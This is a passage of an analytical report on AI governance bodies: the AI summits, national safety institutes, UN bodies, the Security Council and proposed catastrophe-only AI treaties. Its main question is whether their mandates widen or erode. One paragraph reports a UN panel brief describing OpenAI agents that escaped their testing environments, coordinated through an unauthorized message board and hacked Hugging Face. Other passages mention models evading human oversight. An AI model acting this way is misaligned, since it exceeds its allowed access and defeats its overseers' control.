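The AI bodies that governments have created since 2023 include a series of summits, government institutes that test AI models, and two UN bodies. None can compel a company or a state to do anything. They are too young to appear in either the Authority project's data or Liu's main results, but some began with remits close to catastrophe-only, so they offer a first, small test of whether such a remit lasts.

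### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its government limited the agenda to two dangers from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. People might misuse these models, for example to make biological weapons, or lose control of them. More than a hundred civil-society groups and experts complained beforehand that this agenda left out harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

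| Summit | Who signed the main text | Extreme risk in the text | What AI companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Several agreed to let governments help test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Ministers discussed models that might evade human oversight | 16 agreed to define risks they would treat as intolerable |
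| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or the UK | None | No new joint promise on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations | None, though security was one of seven themes | Some agreed to share data on AI use and test models in more languages |

The summits' agenda began to widen in Seoul, where South Korea, which hosted with Britain, added innovation and inclusivity to safety. Yet the Seoul summit also produced the most demanding commitment on extreme risk of any summit so far. Sixteen companies made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

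President Emmanuel Macron dropped "safety" from the title of the Paris meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. He wanted investment in French AI and announced €109 billion, mostly private money. The agenda covered jobs, culture and public-interest AI, and the final statement added energy use and market concentration. Signatories commended the first two summits for their work on safety, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

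The United States and Britain, which had led on AI safety in 2023, both refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

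India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and organized it around seven themes, including skills, science and access to computing power. It presented the meeting as the first of the series in the Global South. Many more governments signed the declaration than before, including the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's. On safety, the declaration favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, which Washington could easily accept. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, still rejected global governance of AI outright at the summit.

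### Three ways to set the scope

Shortly before the Paris summit, thirty researchers, including a former adviser to the British prime minister who had hosted Bletchley, set out three scopes the organizers could choose from in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). The summits could deal only with the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. They could also cover the benefits of advanced AI, such as faster scientific discovery, as at Seoul. Or they could take in AI issues that don't depend on advanced systems, such as ordinary cybersecurity and misinformation, as France was about to do.

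Each summit had therefore widened the scope by one step. The researchers saw advantages in this, because a meeting devoted only to dangers might seem too negative and attract fewer participants. But the widest option could replace a small group of advanced developers with a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summits into disputes like those over social media.

Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit series into two tracks. In the first, a core group of about sixteen governments, including the United States and China, would set its own agenda and handle the governance of advanced AI with the leading companies. The second would be more open and cover AI in the public interest, with its agenda set by the summit's host. If leaders signed declarations, Velasco and colleagues wanted the political effort to go into the first track. The split would let hosts pursue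 their own priorities without displacing the series' original subject.

India did not adopt the proposal for a protected track on advanced AI. The diagnosis behind the proposal still looks right, because the summits have no charter or permanent secretariat and each host largely sets the agenda. The remedy was weaker, because it depended on support from the American government, which had said by February 2025 that it did not want such a track.

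The scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley did stay close to its subject. The first full edition, in January 2025, also covered privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second, in February 2026, concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report has kept the same chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat inside Britain's AI institute, while each summit has had a new host. Permanent staff helped to keep the report on its subject, contrary to theories that bureaucrats cause mandate creep.

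### The institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models and study their dangers. Both governments later renamed their institutes and cut their remits.

The British institute had planned from the start to study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as AI's effects on society. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI, including for fraud and making images of child sexual abuse.

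Dropping bias brought the institute closer to a catastrophe-only remit, but the change also added fraud, which is far from catastrophe. The institute kept more of its earlier work than the announcement suggested. It has continued to study how well chatbots change people's political opinions, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

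The American change went further. President Joe Biden's government had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, under an executive order that Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The announcement omitted loss of control, one of Bletchley's two dangers.

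The center also took on work that its predecessor had not done. Lutnick told it to assess rival countries' AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than American models, easier to hijack, and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. The check on narratives went beyond security problems such as hijacking and into political content, the sort of subject that Kyle had just removed from the British institute's work.

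Both changes took only an announcement because no law set out either institute's tasks. A new minister can redirect a national institute in a day, whereas an international body answers to many governments, and the IMF's members have shown how hard it is for them to agree to drop anything. A national institute's work is therefore easier to narrow, but any subject can be dropped, including the catastrophic risks that the institutes were created to study.

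The safety institutes' international network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Velasco and colleagues counted nine countries and the European AI Office as members. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name describes the work they can still agree to do together, which is working out how to test models.

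### The UN panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 in a resolution adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software, help for countries that lack AI skills, and the social, cultural and linguistic effects of AI.

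These remits cover a very wide range of subjects but give the bodies very little power. Their one firm boundary is that both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, notes that the meeting that launched the Dialogue that September left military AI out. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This accusation of mandate creep came before the panel had started work, and the panel could only write reports.

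The panel's work since then has mostly fitted its remit. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was within the panel's remit because a scientific panel on AI risk exists to explain such incidents, and the agents were civilian.

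The limit on giving advice is harder to enforce. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he called on the Security Council to support licensing for frontier AI. The panel had not recommended licensing and may not prescribe policy. Members may speak for themselves, but news reports introduced Bengio as the panel's co-chair, and audiences will not always distinguish his views from the panel's. If the panel's influence ever extends beyond its mandate, this is a likely way for it to happen.

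The Dialogue could hardly exceed its remit, which covers almost any question about civilian AI. It ends in a summary by the co-chairs that binds nobody. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* reports that the Dialogue will meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and quotes Isabella Wilkinson, a Chatham House researcher, who called the two new bodies "a symbolic triumph".

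### The Security Council

The Security Council's discussion of AI narrowed while the summits' broadened. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records speakers raising disinformation, autonomous weapons, surveillance and the climate. The secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024.

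An open debate in September 2025 covered a still wider range of subjects. Russia's delegate warned about lost jobs and the digital divide, and Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The American delegate said his government totally rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies and dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

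On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed it. France argued that AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council used the same kind of argument to extend its work to terrorist financing in resolution 1373 and laboratory security in resolution 1540. France's argument starts from weapons, where the Council's claim to act is strongest.

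Several speakers wanted narrow rules. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. These requests carry some weight because they came from companies that the rules would bind, though large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

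The permanent members were divided over how to govern AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Kratsios telling the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, disagreed and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the session. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that China is open to international oversight inside the UN.

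With the United States opposed, the Council is unlikely to call AI a threat to the peace soon. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the session, found that AI's implications for Article 39 were still underdeveloped and that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a dedicated body. It recommended adapting the Council's existing arrangements, for example by including AI in its work on particular countries and in its expert groups. That might be sensible, but it is also how a subject becomes part of a body's operations without a vote. This was already happening in counter-terrorism, where members prepared a statement in September 2026 after reportedly tense talks over its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

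### Safety in Barbados

Two months later Guterres and the government of Barbados co-hosted a summit in Bridgetown, outside the main series, that put "safety" back in the title. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety* (2026) describes the summit's aim as closing the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. Much of the outcome concerned that ability.

Guterres, whose term ends this month, called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for credible evaluations of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway also called for control of frontier models. These requests would have fit the agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit.

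The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit's main text, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors so that every country could have basic computing power. Xinhua is China's state news agency and may have stressed points Beijing favors, but Finland's transport ministry also described sharing the benefits of AI more evenly as part of the main message.

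Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). This is a good argument for testing and regulation, since a government with no experts cannot check a company's claims. It does less to justify computing power for general use, where it resembles the World Health Organization's argument about nuclear weapons.

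### Creep, dilution or politics

Little of this is mandate creep as defined here. The summits have no charter to exceed, the UN panel has largely kept to its mandate, and ministers openly announced the changes to the institutes. The Security Council comes closest, because it has a charter with a trigger term that might one day be interpreted to cover AI, but so far it has only held meetings on the subject.

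Dilution describes the summits better. The fisheries inspectors who took up labour conditions kept inspecting catches, but the summits added subjects until, within fifteen months, the original one, catastrophic harm, had disappeared from the main text. Ordinary politics can explain this. Each host wanted its own priorities on the agenda, and most of the governments it invited have no frontier AI company to regulate. They have little to contribute to a meeting about the dangers of frontier models and much to gain from one about access to computing power. As the subject widened, the list of signers grew from 28 countries and the EU to 88 countries and organizations.

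Such weak bodies are a poor guide to one with binding powers. Governments give up almost nothing when they add a subject to a declaration, as when they supported the Security Council's Ebola resolution. States would fight harder over the subjects of an inspectorate that could enter their data centres. A treaty and a fixed budget would also make the original subject harder to drop. The summits therefore probably exaggerate both how fast a catastrophe-only body would widen and how easily it would lose its original purpose, and they provide no evidence about deepening.

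These cases suggest that a large membership and a narrow subject are hard to combine. In 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, reached a narrow bilateral agreement on AI incidents outside the summits and the UN.

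## Proposed AI agreements limited to catastrophe

Governments have not yet founded an AI body with a catastrophe-only mandate, but researchers have drafted texts for one. As in the cases above, its growth would probably depend less on the clauses that state its purpose than on who interprets the trigger term, who can change the technical rules and how hard the treaty is to amend.

### A ban on superintelligence

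The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

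Most of the obligations are the same in both versions, but different states would be in charge. In the November draft, an Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. In the website draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency has a fifteen-member council with the same mix of permanent and elected seats as the Security Council, but no vetoes.

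Both versions have a very narrow purpose. Members promise not to build superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot test for this, because the treaty would already have failed if such an AI existed. Instead, members must assume that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. In practice, the trigger is the size of a training run (the computation that produces or modifies a model), which inspectors can measure in basic arithmetic operations.

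Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about three times that for a model it released in late 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report its plans, show the body its code and data, and wait for approval. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission.

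To enforce these limits, members would move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. "Large" means more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the website draft, the agency could keep inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at these facilities, and it could have chips switched off if it couldn't verify their use. It could also inspect a suspected site elsewhere if a majority of the council agreed, and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Such a body would start with more intrusive powers than nuclear inspectors gained over decades, so it would have less room to deepen its powers.

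The agency's control over research could still deepen. The proposed agreement would restrict work on better training methods, more efficient chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, place auditors inside organizations and monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to work in these fields.

The two versions differ most in how the rules can be revised. In both, the director-general, who heads the staff, can immediately change the compute limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. In the November draft, approval requires both the United States and China to agree, and every other member has to accept the result. In the website draft, approval requires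 a majority of the council members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could tighten the rules for everyone. The council can also raise the limit of 20 surprise inspections per country a year by majority vote.

Under the website draft, changing the purpose of an article is much harder. Such an amendment passes only if every member accepts it, or if the council recommends it and no member rejects it within 90 days. Similar rules led members of the chemical weapons organization to reinterpret their treaty in 2018 instead of amending it. Reinterpretation would be even easier for the AI body, because both drafts let it modify the scope of "dangerous AI activities" over time.

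Leaving would be difficult too. Under the website draft, the treaty has no end date, and a member that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice. During that year it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. After it leaves, other members may still take "protective actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. These can include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The restrictions reflect the drafters' view that one defector could kill everyone. But members of most organizations can resist mandate growth by threatening to leave, and that threat would be much weaker here.

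Several clauses would also bring in subjects other than superintelligence.

- The body could allow larger training runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It would therefore influence which industries got better AI.
- Under the website draft, members would need authorization to sell non-members even ordinary chips if they are reasonably advanced. Chips of this kind go into phones and cars, so the agency would have a role in general trade policy.
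- The website draft protects whistleblowers who report any "activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". Read literally, this includes engineered viruses.
- Members could give the agency money to promote beneficial uses of safe AI, which would add something like the promotional half of the IAEA.

The mandate is most open to widening in the conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and misuse, as well as on safety, before they lift the restrictions. A halt that states had accepted to prevent extinction might then continue because they disagreed about unemployment.

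One clause in the website draft would work against mandate creep by letting inspectors on surprise inspections pass only information relevant to the treaty to the council. Under such a rule, the fisheries inspectors could have noticed the confiscated passports but could not have added a chapter on labour to their report.

### A pause that depends on tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a lighter regime, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Under the treaty, companies could keep building larger models, but those whose models exceeded a compute threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management. Governments would stop a project only if a network of national AI safety institutes found that the model posed an "unacceptable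 risk".

The proposal lists provisions but has no amendment or exit clause, and it doesn't set a compute threshold. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add measures other than computation. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. In 2025, a threshold of 10^25 would cover only large companies, while 10^21 would also cover many university departments.

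The trigger term, unacceptable risk, is also loosely defined. Such a risk can come from loss of control, malicious use or "other malfunction risks". Earlier, the paper counts bias and unreliability as malfunctions and fake content as malicious use. An institute could therefore claim the power to pause a model because it was biased. It might never do so, since "unacceptable" is a strong word, but the institute would decide which risks were unacceptable. The paper excludes global inequality and harm to the labour market and the environment, but only in setting out its own scope. Negotiators who wanted a catastrophe-only treaty would have to write those exclusions into the treaty text.

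Developers would also have to convince institutes that a model is safe enough. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so an institute could always say it was not convinced. Numerical limits on risk would leave it less discretion. American nuclear regulators, for example, set a goal that new reactors have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could require developers to show that risks are below a set level, but nobody can yet calculate such probabilities for AI with any confidence.

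The treaty would have no powerful secretariat that could seek more work, and each government would enforce pauses on its own territory. But it would depend on institutes that ministers can redirect by announcement, as the British and American governments did in 2025. If the American institute had held powers under the treaty when the commerce secretary told it to assess rival countries' AI, the treaty's scope could have widened in practice without a vote by the other members.

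| | MIRI's drafts | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence | Prevent unacceptable risk from advanced general-purpose AI |
| Working trigger | Size of the training run | The institutes' judgement of a model above the compute line |
| Compute lines | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 | One line, which the institutes set |
| Inspection | Permanent monitoring of large chip clusters, and surprise inspections | Audits of models and companies, and on-site inspections |
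| Who revises the rules | Director-general for 30 days, then the council | The institutes |
| Amendment | Unanimity, or no objection within 90 days (website draft) | No provision |
| Exit | A year's notice, after giving up large clusters (website draft) | No provision |

### Why the compute line would have to move

As a precedent for numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That cap could stay the same because it applied to the size of the explosion itself. Computation is only a proxy for what an AI model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation.

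Suppose a treaty covers training runs above 10^25 operations because its founders believe a model trained at that scale could help somebody make a biological weapon. If the computation needed for this ability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen 81-fold after four years.

| Years after founding | Operations needed for the same ability | H100 chips needed for a ten-week run | Price of the chips in 2025 |
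|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1,600 | $50 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 530 | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 180 | $5.6 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 60 | $1.9 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 20 | $600,000 |

The chip figures follow from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The estimate is for chips running at nearly full speed, so a real project would need more of them, though renting them would cost far less than buying them.

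When the treaty begins, it covers only developers that can use $50 million worth of chips for ten weeks, mostly large companies. To cover models of the same ability four years later, the body would have to lower its threshold 81-fold, and it would then supervise start-ups, university laboratories and perhaps hospitals training their own models. If it left the threshold at 10^25 operations, a company could stay just under it and build a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 operations at the founding, well beyond what the founders thought dangerous. The body would therefore have to supervise more kinds of developers to keep serving its original purpose.

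The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, plausibly between five and fourteen. Halving every eight months gives a 64-fold fall over four years, and the ends of the range give about 11-fold and nearly 800-fold. The estimate may be out of date, since the data end in 2023. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

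MIRI's limits start lower, so they would soon have to cover computers that ordinary people own. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. After four years, one H100 could do in a day and a half what had taken 10^22 operations at the start. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is the main reason they would restrict research, since the limits could stay roughly where they are if nobody discovered more efficient methods. The body would therefore have to control either more computers or more research, and either would deepen its mandate.

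A good objection to the 81-fold cut is that it assumes an ability stays equally dangerous, when governments may stockpile vaccines and companies may fix the software flaws that a model could exploit. Founders who don't know where the danger begins will also tend to set the threshold too low. A sensible regulator would stop supervising models of a certain ability if people had used them for four years without disaster. But it is hard to get a body to relax its rules. The IMF never declared that any of its newer subjects had stopped being macrocritical, and the director-general's emergency power in the MIRI drafts is suited only to tightening rules, because it depends on a security risk.

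### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American state legislators have tried to define catastrophe directly, with numbers of casualties and amounts of damage. Under a law that California adopted in September 2025, known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways:

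- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" and the list of causes keep this definition narrow more effectively than the numbers do. Over time, AI products might contribute to more than 50 suicides or billions of dollars in lost wages, but these harms would build up across many cases and not fit the listed causes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a looser definition. It covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. In a treaty, a phrase like that last one would be the obvious place for the mandate to start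 widening.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. MIRI's definition differs far more, since it counts superintelligence only if it could kill all eight billion people. A treaty could be called "catastrophe-only" with a threshold as low as the states', as high as MIRI's, or anywhere in between.

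California's threshold suits a law that mainly makes companies publish safety plans and report incidents. The same threshold would be low for an international body that could halt a company's work, since governments regularly cope with accidents that kill 50 people. At 3% inflation, the $1 billion figure would also lose half its real value in about 24 years, and a treaty may last much longer than that and be harder to amend than a state law.

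A numerical threshold also doesn't remove the need for judgement. The law covers the risk of a disaster, so somebody has to decide whether 50 deaths are foreseeable before anyone has died. A body that feared a budget cut, or a powerful member that disliked a rival's company, could judge them foreseeable too often.

California's procedure for updating its law is more cautious than MIRI's. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state department must review that definition each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them, so the body that granted the power also controls its growth. This may be too slow for a treaty, because 81-fold progress in four years would leave little time for dozens of parliaments to ratify each revision.

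### Singapore's convention and the Nordic declaration

The governments that proposed new AI institutions in September 2026 were much less precise. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a short declaration led by Finland and Norway. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

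The signatories limited their proposals to frontier models and serious safety and security risks. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not define those thresholds or say who would decide that a model had crossed one. Crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, so a loose trigger would do little harm at first. It would matter much more if members later gave the institution power to stop a model and kept the same trigger.

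The signatories also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they wanted every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This is a modest version of the demand that broadened the agenda of the AI summits.

Five days later, at the UN General Assembly, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged states to consider a broader "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also suggested an institution that could set common technical standards, citing the IAEA and the UN's telecommunications agency. He thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

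Two of the three risks Balakrishnan described, loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, would fit a catastrophe-only treaty. The third, in Garekar's summary, was "pervasive political and socio-economic disruption", which could include unemployment, inequality and election campaigns. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that the minister described this risk more narrowly at an Asia Society discussion, as damage to public trust and political debate. Even that version would bring an international body into disputes over political speech, a subject on which governments rarely agree.

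Singapore had signed the Nordic declaration the same week, so a government can support a narrow text while wanting a wider regime. As a member, it would probably welcome a broad reading of that text later.

Under a framework convention, unlike the MIRI drafts, states first ratify a treaty with general principles and then negotiate protocols with specific duties, as they did on climate change. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for using this form for AI. Villalobos and Maas think it can connect several issues and suit states ready for different levels of commitment. They recognize that it could become too broad, so they recommend listing the possible protocols at the start, with timetables.

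A framework convention covers a broad subject from the start, but states must normally consent to each new duty, and those that refuse a protocol are not bound by it. Adding duties this way would not be mandate creep, and a government worried about losing control might prefer it to a narrow treaty whose council can rewrite the definitions. But voluntary protocols have an obvious weakness for preventing catastrophe, because the country whose laboratories pose the greatest danger could decline to join.

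Part of the academic case for a regime limited to frontier AI is that outsiders can check compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and audit. Auditors can examine a training run or an incident report, but they have no comparable way to verify that a country is free of political disruption. A body with that job would have to fall back on general advice, as the IMF does with countries that don't borrow. Velasco and colleagues proposed a separate summit track for a different reason, to keep other subjects from displacing advanced AI.

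### A clause that denies power

Treaty drafters can also list what a body may not do. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is a recent example. During the negotiations, opponents claimed that it would let the WHO impose lockdowns, so the negotiators added a clause saying that nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's secretariat, including its director-general, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The clause also says that the secretariat cannot require countries to take specific actions, such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns.

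This wording has legal value because of the doctrine of implied powers. Preventing a pandemic could seem to require many unwritten powers, and an explicit denial makes them much harder to claim. The examples also help, because a government can point to the exact measure it fears.

An AI body could not copy the clause as it stands, because it may have to stop a training run to prevent a catastrophe, and that takes authority to require a specific action. Negotiators would have to grant that authority in one article and deny all other authority, for instance by stating that no organ of the body may direct national policy on employment, copyright, privacy or political speech. Even with that ban, the body could still press governments in other ways. The FATF's recommendations are not binding, but governments change their laws to stay off its lists.

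The words "no organ" would matter because the WHO clause restrains only the secretariat. The agreement's member states, meeting as its conference, could still adopt a broader reading of their treaty, as the members of the chemical weapons organization did.

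## Would a catastrophe-only mandate stay minimal?

No catastrophe-only AI body exists to observe, so the best evidence is what happened to older bodies once governments put them to work.

| Body | Trigger term | Who interprets it | What grew | What held it back | What governments reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | "Threat to the peace" | The Council itself | Widened to famine, coups, terrorism and disease, and deepened to laws for every state | Vetoes, and European judges | Coercive tasks in Somalia, and the lack of any review for people on the al-Qaida list |
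| NATO | "Armed attack" in Europe or North America | Member governments, unanimously | Widened to crisis operations far from members' territory | Members that blocked action or stayed out | Most operations abroad, but not the task itself |
| IMF | "Macrocritical" for advice, "critical" for loan conditions | Staff and management, with the Board's approval | Widened to climate, gender and digital money, and deepened through structural conditions | A flat budget and, since 2025, American pressure | The need for a waiver after missing a structural condition, and some climate work |
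| FATF | None in a treaty, only ministers' lists of tasks | Members' officials, with ministers' endorsement | Widened from drug money to terrorism, weapons and tax crimes, and deepened through public lists | Very little | Guidance that helped governments to restrict charities |
| IAEA safeguards | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Staff, then the Board | Deepened through wider declarations and access | Each state's right to refuse the Additional Protocol | Extra access in Iran, twice |
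| OPCW | Breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states, by a two-thirds vote | Deepened to naming attackers in Syria | The need for a new decision on any other country | Nothing so far |
| Test-ban commission | A nuclear explosion | Member states, not staff | Widened to tsunami warnings | Consensus, and a treaty that leaves judgement to states | Nothing |

Governments took back particular powers and operations more readily than they removed whole subjects from an institution's mandate. The strongest limit on mandate creep was each state's right to stay out of a change, which let Brazil decline the Additional Protocol and about half of NATO's members avoid the war in Libya. An AI treaty could grant that right only sparingly, because a single country that stayed out might build a dangerous system.

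The argument that an AI body is likely to outgrow its mandate has four premises. First, the term "catastrophe" is as elastic as "threat to the peace". Second, preventing a catastrophe means governing whatever leads up to it. Third, institutions keep powers they gain during crises. Fourth, capable institutions attract new tasks. All four premises are partly true, but they predict different kinds of growth.

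### An elastic word

Even people who worry mainly about extinction use "catastrophe" broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists four kinds of catastrophic outcome: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. A body with authority over all four could claim an interest in military budgets and in how governments treat their opponents.

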